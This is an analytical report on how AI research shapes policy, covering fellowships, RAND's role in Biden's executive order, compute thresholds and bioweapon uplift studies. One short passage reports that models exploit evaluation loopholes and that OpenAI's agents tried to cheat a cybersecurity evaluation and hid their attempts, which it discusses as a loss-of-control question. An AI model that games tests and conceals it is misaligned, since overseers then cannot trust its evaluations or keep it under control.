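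His answer on conflicts of interest is less convincing. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, and some of its leaders work for them. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it does in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, and recusal is harder when nearly every frontier developer has a stake in where a legal threshold falls.

The proposal also predates the UN panel. Bommasani mentioned the panel in a footnote and doubted its future because of Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025. The panel has since done some of what he had in mind by including only findings with broad agreement, though among 40 people rather than the thousands who attend NeurIPS.

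### How quickly the findings age

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out two months later, which is quick for a document with more than 100 contributors. But Anthropic announced Mythos nine weeks after the report came out, so the report soon lacked the leading example of a model with hacking abilities.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a tripling in a year, or a doubling every seven or eight months. At that rate, the half hour would have become about an hour by the time the FRONTIER Act reached the House in July 2026, and an hour and a half by December. If coding had instead kept pace with the UK institute's estimate for hacking tasks, a doubling every four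 months, the December figure would be four hours. These extrapolations suggest that a legislator who quoted the half hour at the end of 2026 would have been giving a figure three to eight times too low.

The report's qualitative findings stayed accurate longer. It warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Five months after publication, OpenAI's agents tried to cheat a cybersecurity evaluation and hid their attempts.

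The statement that current systems "lack the capabilities" for a loss of control is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and OpenAI did stop its agents. The UN panel's brief defined it as humans being unable to *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system, which is much closer to what happened. An official comparing the two documents could mistake the change in definition for a change in the evidence.

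Short briefs reduce the delay but don't remove it. The UN panel published its brief two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. By then, members of Congress were already citing the incident in support of legislation. Legislators in Washington could also question investigators and company staff. The brief will probably matter more in the many countries where, according to the panel, nobody in government could have tested the agents or checked OpenAI's claims about them.

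## How much influence do staff fellows and think tanks have on the text?

International scientific reports leave governments to turn findings into rules. Staff fellows and think tanks can help write those rules, because a fellow may work in the office drafting a bill and a think tank can send officials proposed wording. The public seldom sees this work and knows about it mostly from fellows describing their own jobs, from leaks, and from politicians who object. The best-documented case since 2023 is the RAND Corporation's help with President Biden's executive order on AI, which was in effect for less than fifteen months.

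### How a fellowship works

Fellows often stay in a public office for a year or two, and an outside organisation usually pays their salary. TechCongress, a nonprofit that a former congressional staffer started in 2015, sends technologists only to Congress. It had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, 35 of whom had moved into permanent staff jobs, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The Horizon Institute for Public Service is newer and also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. Its 2025 cohort of 27 was its largest until then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs a third programme.

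Horizon chooses the fellows, and the offices then choose among them. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints Horizon's call for applicants, candidates answer written questions, sit interviews and complete a short paid work test. Successful applicants train remotely for three months and then approach the offices they would like to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare. Horizon says nearly all find a place and most get several offers. Fellows earn $130,000 a year plus $17,000 in place of benefits, and senior fellows earn at least $190,000.

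Once a fellow starts work, the host directs everything they do. In Congress, fellows write letters and memoranda, do research, and staff hearings and meetings, according to TechCongress. The member decides which ideas go forward. When an idea succeeds, the member's name goes on it, so there is normally no public record of the fellow's part.

Members of both parties take fellows, and TechCongress says it serves the two sides equally. Its 2026 list, *Where They're Serving*, has eight fellows working for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for a committee whose side isn't named. One of the 15 works for Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. The list gives that fellow's subject as consumer protection and privacy, so the placement alone doesn't show that the fellow helped write the act.

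### What fellows take credit for

Fellowship programmes make large claims about their fellows' influence, and nearly all the evidence comes from the programmes themselves. TechCongress says on its achievements page that its fellows helped organise the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, helped draft a House report on technology monopolies, and were "driving enactment" of a 2021 law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. Its founder has also written, in a New America collection, that fellows wrote the technology provisions of the COVID relief packages.

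None of these is a clause in an AI law. The Altman hearing comes closest, because Altman used it to propose the licences that Senator Blumenthal later adopted. Organising a hearing can affect who speaks, but Altman would presumably have found a public platform without a fellow's help.

Some fellows describe working on the text of an AI bill. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* describes a student, Allison Jia, who spent a summer with the Senate's homeland security committee and joined a team settling the final content of the PREPARED for AI Act, a 2024 bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI. The account is plausible, but it doesn't identify any sentence in the bill as hers.

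Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a fuller account of the job in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026). AAAS quickly assembled a six-person "rapid response" group on AI in 2023. Wagstaff interviewed on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on the 30th. She spent the next year advising Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

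She did technical analysis of other people's AI bills, trained Kelly's staff to use AI, and met companies, constituents and agencies to hear what they wanted. For new legislation, she drew up a list of ideas and Kelly told her which ones he preferred. She then developed those with colleagues and looked for allies in the other party.

One idea became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on 30 July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff arrived. It would have the commerce secretary write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and run a public campaign in several languages. The campaign would explain what AI systems can and can't do, where people encounter them, and how to protect their data and avoid deception. Wagstaff illustrates the need with the example of lawyers whose court filings cited cases invented by a chatbot. By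 early 2026, a database she cites listed 891 legal decisions involving problems of this kind.

Wagstaff probably influenced the bill. She was in the office at the right time and the text matches the idea she describes, but the evidence comes from her own talk. The bill places no requirements on AI companies. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education, and it isn't among the enacted measures she listed in February 2026.

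Even a good fellow's bill tends to stall, perhaps because AI text mostly becomes law inside larger bills. In the 2023–2024 Congress, Wagstaff found AI provisions in two defence acts, an aviation act, a law on nuclear safety and one on detecting drugs, but "no AI regulation action". In the current Congress, she found a defence act that creates a team to assess AI models and a steering committee on AI's future, along with the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual images, which passed as its own bill. A fellow on the committee that writes the defence bill therefore probably has a better chance of getting a sentence into law than one in a senator's personal office, regardless of the quality of their ideas.

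Wagstaff is more hopeful than this record might suggest, and tells scientists that individual voices "can have large influence". She advises them to write a one-page brief and, ideally, deliver it in person. Submitting a public comment seems less promising, since more than 10,000 people and organisations sent comments on the White House's AI Action Plan.

### RAND and Executive Order 14110

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that has long advised the US government, especially on defence. Its president, Jason Matheny, founded CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, and worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, so he knew many of the officials who would write the White House's AI policy.

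On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on advanced technology and national security. On 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks on AI. In December, Politico reported, based on internal material, that RAND had been closely involved in writing the order.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized that report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND helped the White House draft the order, and RAND's senior information scientist and colleagues had provided "substantial" written drafts. They worked mainly on Section 4, which covered AI safety and security.

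That section contained the new duties on companies. According to a chart by the law firm Brownstein, developers of "dual-use foundation models" (powerful general models that could threaten national security) had to tell the government about their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster also had to report it. The Commerce Department was to define which models and clusters counted, and a threshold based on computing power applied until it did.

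RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which is much less than "substantial" drafts. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that he also said RAND exists to research critical topics and share that research. The two accounts disagree about how much RAND wrote, but in both, RAND supplied material for the order.

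Cruz added that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because RAND may already have been sending drafts to the White House when Alstott testified, in which case he could have been recommending what he expected the order to say. The leading developers had also promised the White House in July to have their models tested, so some of the ideas were widely shared by September.

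Under the grades used here, this is probable influence, and about as strong as that grade gets. RAND had access, the timing fits, and its president said it had helped. This isn't documented influence because the confirmation came from RAND, not from the officials responsible for the order. The order's preamble, as published by the White House, lists several earlier federal documents the order builds on, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, but doesn't mention RAND.

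The case is less useful for understanding how a technical finding becomes a rule. The reporting duties were mainly a way to get future findings, because they required companies to hand over test results that the government could not otherwise demand. Three years later, CAISI still depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models.

Cruz also distorted the order in his letter. He called Section 4 a "plan to control speech" and said the order would decide what content Americans could see. The section's reporting duties covered weights, tests and computers. Another part dealt with labelling AI-generated content, which gives the charge some basis, but a reader of the letter alone would not guess that much of Section 4 concerned the security of powerful models.

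On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Biden's order with another, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In April 2024, two RAND researchers had warned in a paper on AI and misinformation that a new president could overturn the order, and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Trump's own order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's. But the new order relies on voluntary review instead of a duty to report, which was RAND's strongest contribution to Biden's order. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained in response to the June order that presidents had built up and torn down safeguards for frontier models several times since 2023 "by the stroke of a pen".

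### Think-tank ideas in later bills

The clearest claim in 2025 that a think tank influenced a bill comes from Senator Cruz, who opposed both. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, called the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, a "key player" in creating the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. He said that the original bill copied the European Union's strict approach and that the forum had used federal grant money to promote such laws. He had a reason to exaggerate the forum's role, because a bill is easier to attack if it seems to come from Washington activists. This evidence does not show that the forum influenced the text, but the question would be worth tracing through the drafts. Texas enacted a much narrower version in June 2025.

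In Congress, the closest matches between outside advice and bill text are still the R Street analyst's moratorium on state AI laws and the gap in the Great American AI Act that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out. Both men published their advice, so it can be compared with the bills, but no sponsor has credited them.

This kind of influence is easier to see in California than in Congress. Advocacy groups can formally sponsor a California bill, and the legislature's staff name the sponsors in the official analysis, as they did with Secure AI Project and the other sponsors of SB 53. Congress has no such list of the groups that draft clauses for its members.

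### One funder behind much of the network

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and RAND $16 million in 2023. It also supports Horizon, whose board Matheny had joined and whose fellows sometimes work at RAND.

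In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. That fellow is another possible source of Blumenthal's licensing proposal, besides Altman's testimony.

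Critics thought the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative long-term dangers and away from rules on the harms AI was already causing. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Rules on frontier models might suit an established developer better than its smaller rivals.

The senators' 2024 roadmap contained no binding safety duties for frontier developers, so if the fellows were trying to push the senators' offices towards strict rules on catastrophic risk, they had little success. The fellows may still have affected what the senators read and whom they met.

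The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, while at the White House, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan then helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. However, the records also show that taxpayers were paying Buchanan, because the government reimbursed Georgetown University each month for his salary and benefits. Limits on chip sales also have many supporters with no connection to Anthropic, including the members of both parties who want more limits in this year's defence bill.

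Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them. This seems to me the most likely explanation of the whole network. A donor can change policy by paying for more people of one opinion to take part in policymaking, without giving anyone orders.

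In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He would no longer personally profit from it, but the charity still gains if Anthropic does well.

Cruz went further in 2024, asking four agencies whether outside groups were paying staff to carry out Biden's order. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) first reported the inquiry. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and some nonprofits lend employees to federal agencies and keep paying them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding*, agencies had finished all their early tasks under the order after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, and Cruz guessed from this that they were relying on borrowed employees. He also pointed out that agencies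 don't have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office, so outsiders can't easily check his guess. He was less careful in calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, since a married couple provides most of its funds.

The programmes differ in how much they depend on one donor. TechCongress says in a job advertisement that no funder supplies more than 20% of its budget and that funders have no say over who becomes a fellow or where fellows work. It also says that it takes no positions on policy. Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. A single grant of $11.8 million, or 39% of that total, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

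Defenders of the fellowships answer that Congress has too few people who understand the technology. Wagstaff reports that there were about 90 congressional openings for 36 AAAS fellows. Congress also has a poor record of replacing lost expertise, as the closure of its Office of Technology Assessment showed. Without fellows, many offices would probably get their technical explanations from lobbyists.

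This is a good argument for having fellows, but it doesn't settle who should pay them. At Horizon's rates, filling all 90 openings would cost about $13 million a year. Congress could afford that, and members could then take a fellow's advice without wondering whether a donor had influenced it.

### Think tanks that technology companies fund

Companies also pay for policy research, usually to argue for lighter rules. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, gives examples from Brussels. Before the European Commission proposed its 2020 laws on online platforms, a Google-funded study predicted they would eliminate two million jobs in the EU. The Commission's former chief competition economist soon disputed the figures. During the debate on the AI Act, the Center for Data Innovation claimed that the law would cost the European economy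 €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%.

That centre belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft support. Its founder, Robert Atkinson, spoke at the House roundtable on AI in April 2026. ITIF calls the suggestion that its funders determine its conclusions "intellectually insulting nonsense", and says it has criticised large technology companies and backed reforms they opposed.

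SOMO replies that each think tank may sincerely believe what it publishes, but that companies choose to fund the ones whose analysis helps them. Critics of Open Philanthropy make the same argument, and anyone who accepts it in one case should accept it in the other. But the interests differ in strength. A company that pays for research against a rule saves money directly if the rule fails, whereas safety rules would also impose costs on Anthropic.

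SOMO believes all this activity worked, but its evidence concerns the whole lobbying effort, not any one think tank. The AI Act became law despite the €31 billion estimate, and the late cuts to it came through national governments. Think tanks may have more influence by hosting meetings than by publishing. In September 2021, while the EU was negotiating one of the platform laws, the Atlantic Council invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner with Apple, which funds the think tank. SOMO says no notes exist, so nobody can compare what Apple asked for with the text that followed.

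## How did an amount of computing power become a legal threshold?

RAND helped draft the part of President Biden's executive order that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump rescinded the order, but California's frontier-model law and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold. The European Union's threshold is a tenth as high, at 10^25. Nobody has said publicly who chose either figure, and lawmakers followed only some of researchers' advice about using them.

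### What the number measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

People often mistake this total for a speed. Staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, as 10^26 operations "per second". A computer that fast would need more than 300 billion A100 chips. The mistake did no harm, because SB 53, the law that followed, correctly refers to a total.

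Researchers favoured compute as a measure because models trained with more of it tend to make fewer errors and be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws. A developer can also estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. Using less compute to stay under a threshold usually makes the model worse, so developers have little to gain from evasion. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies.

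Heim and Koessler nevertheless called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use it as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine, and to base the required safeguards mainly on the results of that examination. They also wanted regulators to keep the threshold up to date. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives similar advice.

Researchers made the detailed case for compute thresholds after governments had begun to use them. Heim and Koessler published their paper about seven months after Biden signed the order and described the literature on the subject as scarce. They cite two papers from 2023 that had already suggested such thresholds, one of them led by Markus Anderljung, who later helped to write the EU's code of practice. The idea therefore had a research source, but that doesn't explain why the Biden administration chose 10^26.

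Scaling laws don't imply a particular threshold either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. The four that specify thresholds would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

### A worked example

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

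Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. If the model is "dense", meaning that it uses every parameter for every token, the calculation is:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

A training run of 9 × 10^25 operations is nine times the European threshold but 10% below the American one. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and also exceeds the American threshold.

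This assumes that the law counts the later training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that such training should count, along with other work to improve a model before release. Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most 14%, in the cases they knew. The reinforcement learning in this example adds 22%, so their advice suits this model less well than it suited the models of 2024, and the EU's wording now works better.

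A model's design also affects the total, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its main training run would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold.

Real models have fallen between the two figures. Austria's telecoms regulator put Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the rule implies that Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, close to the amount in the example.

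### How the figure spread

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) set a temporary threshold of 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The commerce secretary was to replace these figures and then update the reporting conditions "as needed on a regular basis". RAND may have suggested the figures, since they are in the section it worked on, but this does not appear in any public account of its drafts.

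The same figure appeared in Brussels four weeks later, when the Spanish presidency proposed stricter duties for models above 10^26, or with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The proposal was in a note of 28 November 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The timing suggests that the negotiators took the number from the American order, but 10^26 is a round number, so the match is weaker evidence than a shared unusual definition would be.

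By 6 December the figure was 10^25. The draft that made the change, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), gives no reason for it. Kutterer (2024) writes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the Commission and the Spanish presidency guided the final agreement, so one of them probably supplied the new number. A likely reason is that 10^26 would have covered no existing model, while 10^25 is thought to have covered GPT-4. The change made the rules stricter, although France, Germany and Italy were then arguing against any binding rules.

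Biden's order probably influenced California's SB 53, although the Assembly staff credited only SB 1047, the EU's Act and the governor's working group. The wording is better evidence of this than the number. Both the order and SB 53 refer to a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's text mentions only floating-point operations. Scott Wiener had already used the threshold in SB 1047, a few months after the order.

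New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Later amendments brought its definitions closer to California's.

| Instrument | Compute figure | Other tests | Who supplied the figure | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (rescinded) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None for models | Unknown; RAND drafted material for the section | The commerce secretary was to update it regularly |
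| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | The Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds | Probably the Commission or the Spanish presidency | The Commission can amend it |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Probably taken from the order | A new state board would have updated it |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Probably the order, through SB 1047 | The legislature must pass a bill |
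| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Unknown; it matches the order and SB 1047 | The legislature must pass a bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (not enacted) | 10^26 | Not compared here | Unknown | Not compared here |

### Which advice survived

The EU mostly kept the idea of a filter. A developer whose model passes 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But crossing the threshold triggers the Act's heavier duties as well as an examination.

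California's SB 53 places no duties on developers for models trained with less than 10^26 operations, however dangerous those models prove to be. The state only encourages developers to report incidents involving them. Until September 2025 the bill also covered some models below that threshold. Assembly staff list the removal of those models among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

The advice to make frequent changes to the number has had less effect. SB 53 requires an annual review, but the review can only produce recommendations to the legislature. The working group had urged policymakers to make it possible to change both the numbers and "the metrics altogether".

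The European Commission has been slow to update the threshold, although the law firm Pinsent Masons describes a statutory duty to do so when necessary. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

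The Commission has been more flexible with a lower figure that helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It proposed 10^22 in draft guidelines and settled on 10^23 in July 2025, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The same guidelines acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy and that the Commission may change its approach, according to *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* (Quinn Emanuel).

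### Should the number go up or down?

People who agree that a threshold is out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use 64 times as much compute as the largest at the end of 2023. A fixed threshold would then cover many models that were no longer among the most advanced, which is an argument for raising it. Assembly staff warned California's legislators of such growth, repeating a projection from the International AI Safety Report that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as in 2023.

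The argument for lowering the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, below both the American and the European thresholds. At the fastest, it would take less than 5 × 10^20, or about two and a half weeks on a single A100. That is hard to believe, so the highest estimate probably can't have held for three years in a row, but even the lowest is a serious problem for a fixed threshold.

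Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It has to rise if it is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day, and fall if it is meant to pick out every model above a fixed level of danger. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both, and add that society may get better at coping with a given AI ability, which would justify raising the threshold.

### Can training compute still identify the strongest models?

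Changing the threshold would not help if training compute stopped indicating how capable a model is. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI doesn't publish these totals. If the estimate is right, a threshold between the two would have covered the older model but not its more capable successor.

Developers can also get more from a model after training by letting it reason for longer or by having it try many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it compares, including Biden's order and the EU's Act, imposes duties based on the compute a model uses when it runs. It suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. The figures are hypothetical, but a developer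 could stay below every threshold in the table this way.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that regulators should count inference compute, which is used to run a model, as well as training compute. Inference compute depends on how people use the model, so nobody knows the total before release. It would therefore make a poor early filter, but regulators could use it to decide when to reassess a model.

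The computer scientist Sara Hooker went further in 2024, calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that she had misdescribed the regulations, which mostly use compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. They added that better measures are harder to obtain. Testers can't measure a model's abilities before it has been trained, for example.

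Their reply is convincing for a law that lets regulators look beyond the threshold, as the EU's does. It is less convincing for SB 53, under which a model that the threshold misses gets no further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler say other rules should cover the danger from small models, which Newsom had raised in his veto of SB 1047, but SB 53 does not include such rules.

### Measuring ability instead

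Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models doesn't use compute. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered" based on classified tests of their hacking ability. These tests measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they have drawbacks one would expect from the researchers' reasons for preferring compute. A developer can estimate training compute from its own plans but can't work out how a model will score on a secret test, though the order lets developers ask the government about models they are still building. The order also wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but dangerous for some other reason.

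California's first yearly review could lead in the same direction, since the Department of Technology may recommend criteria based on capability. The department must first consult academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies.

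## What happened to findings on biological weapons on the way to policy?

A law that covers AI models based on their abilities needs reliable evidence of those abilities. The boldest claims that AI could help with biological weapons came in 2023, before anyone had published a controlled comparison of people working with and without AI. Better studies followed and mostly found small effects or none. Yet when California's legislative staff explained the biological risk in September 2025, they cited only one study, a one-hour classroom exercise from 2023.

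### The claims of 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots named viruses that already worried experts and pointed to published research on them. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified any.

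Their paper also gives good reasons to doubt this. They describe the exercise as qualitative, with no pre-registered plan or detailed records. They write that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert, and that none of the viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, partly because the most dangerous one was out of a non-scientist's reach. No group worked with search engines alone, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added.

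A month later, on 25 July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee about his company's six-month study with biosecurity experts. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that AI systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in misusing biology, but "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that there was a "substantial risk" they would fill in all of them within two to three years. He gave the results only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. A fuller account might have helped attackers, but without one the public could not check the result or the forecast.

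Amodei also gave the caveat in his spoken statement, as the U.S. Senate record shows. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, a summary by an advocacy group, begins its quotations from him with the forecast and omits the caveat in the sentence before it. A congressional aide reading the summary would not have learned what Anthropic had found. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* describes strong reactions from members of both parties.

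In September, most of the Senate attended one of Chuck Schumer's closed forums. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said his engineers had got Meta's Llama 2 model to explain how to make anthrax. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube, which Harris disputed. One senator said the exchange was one of the few moments that caught people's attention. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* relays a different account, in which Zuckerberg's reply made people laugh.

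The two men were arguing about uplift, which a test could have measured by checking whether the model's answer was correct and whether it helped people more than the internet did. According to the senators, the forum moved on to the next speaker instead.

### What the studies measured

RAND, the research organisation that supplied drafts for Biden's executive order, ran one of the first controlled comparisons. It announced preliminary work in *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), 13 days before Biden signed the order, and warned that attacks that had once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI. The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came out in January, almost three months after the order.

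RAND had 15 teams of three play attackers and write attack plans. All the teams had the internet, and some also had a chatbot. Expert judges found no plan likely to succeed, and the plans written with chatbots scored slightly worse, according to DailyAI. A team with long experience of language models scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams, so who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

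OpenAI published its own study the same month. Participants worked alone to find the information needed for one scenario, and some of them used a version of GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024), who reviewed both studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports a dispute over the statistics. OpenAI had applied a correction that set a stricter threshold for significance, and without it the results would have been significant. Such corrections are normal when researchers test many outcomes, because ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But a correction also makes a real effect easier to miss, which is the worse mistake when the question is about safety.

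Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions, because they tested planning and finding information, and nobody tried to make anything. He quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack. In its abstract, RAND concluded only that the "existing generation" of models, which dated from the summer of 2023, did not measurably change the risk. A reader who saw only Walsh's quotation could have applied it to any later model.

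The first large test in a real laboratory ran from June to August 2025, near the start of the period in Amodei's forecast. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. The companies' safety classifiers were turned off, so the classifiers can't explain a weak result.

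Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a gap that narrowly missed significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of the other tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

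The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. It also tested novices, and trained biologists may benefit more from a model because they can recognise a wrong answer. The models were from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for roughly the last two weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

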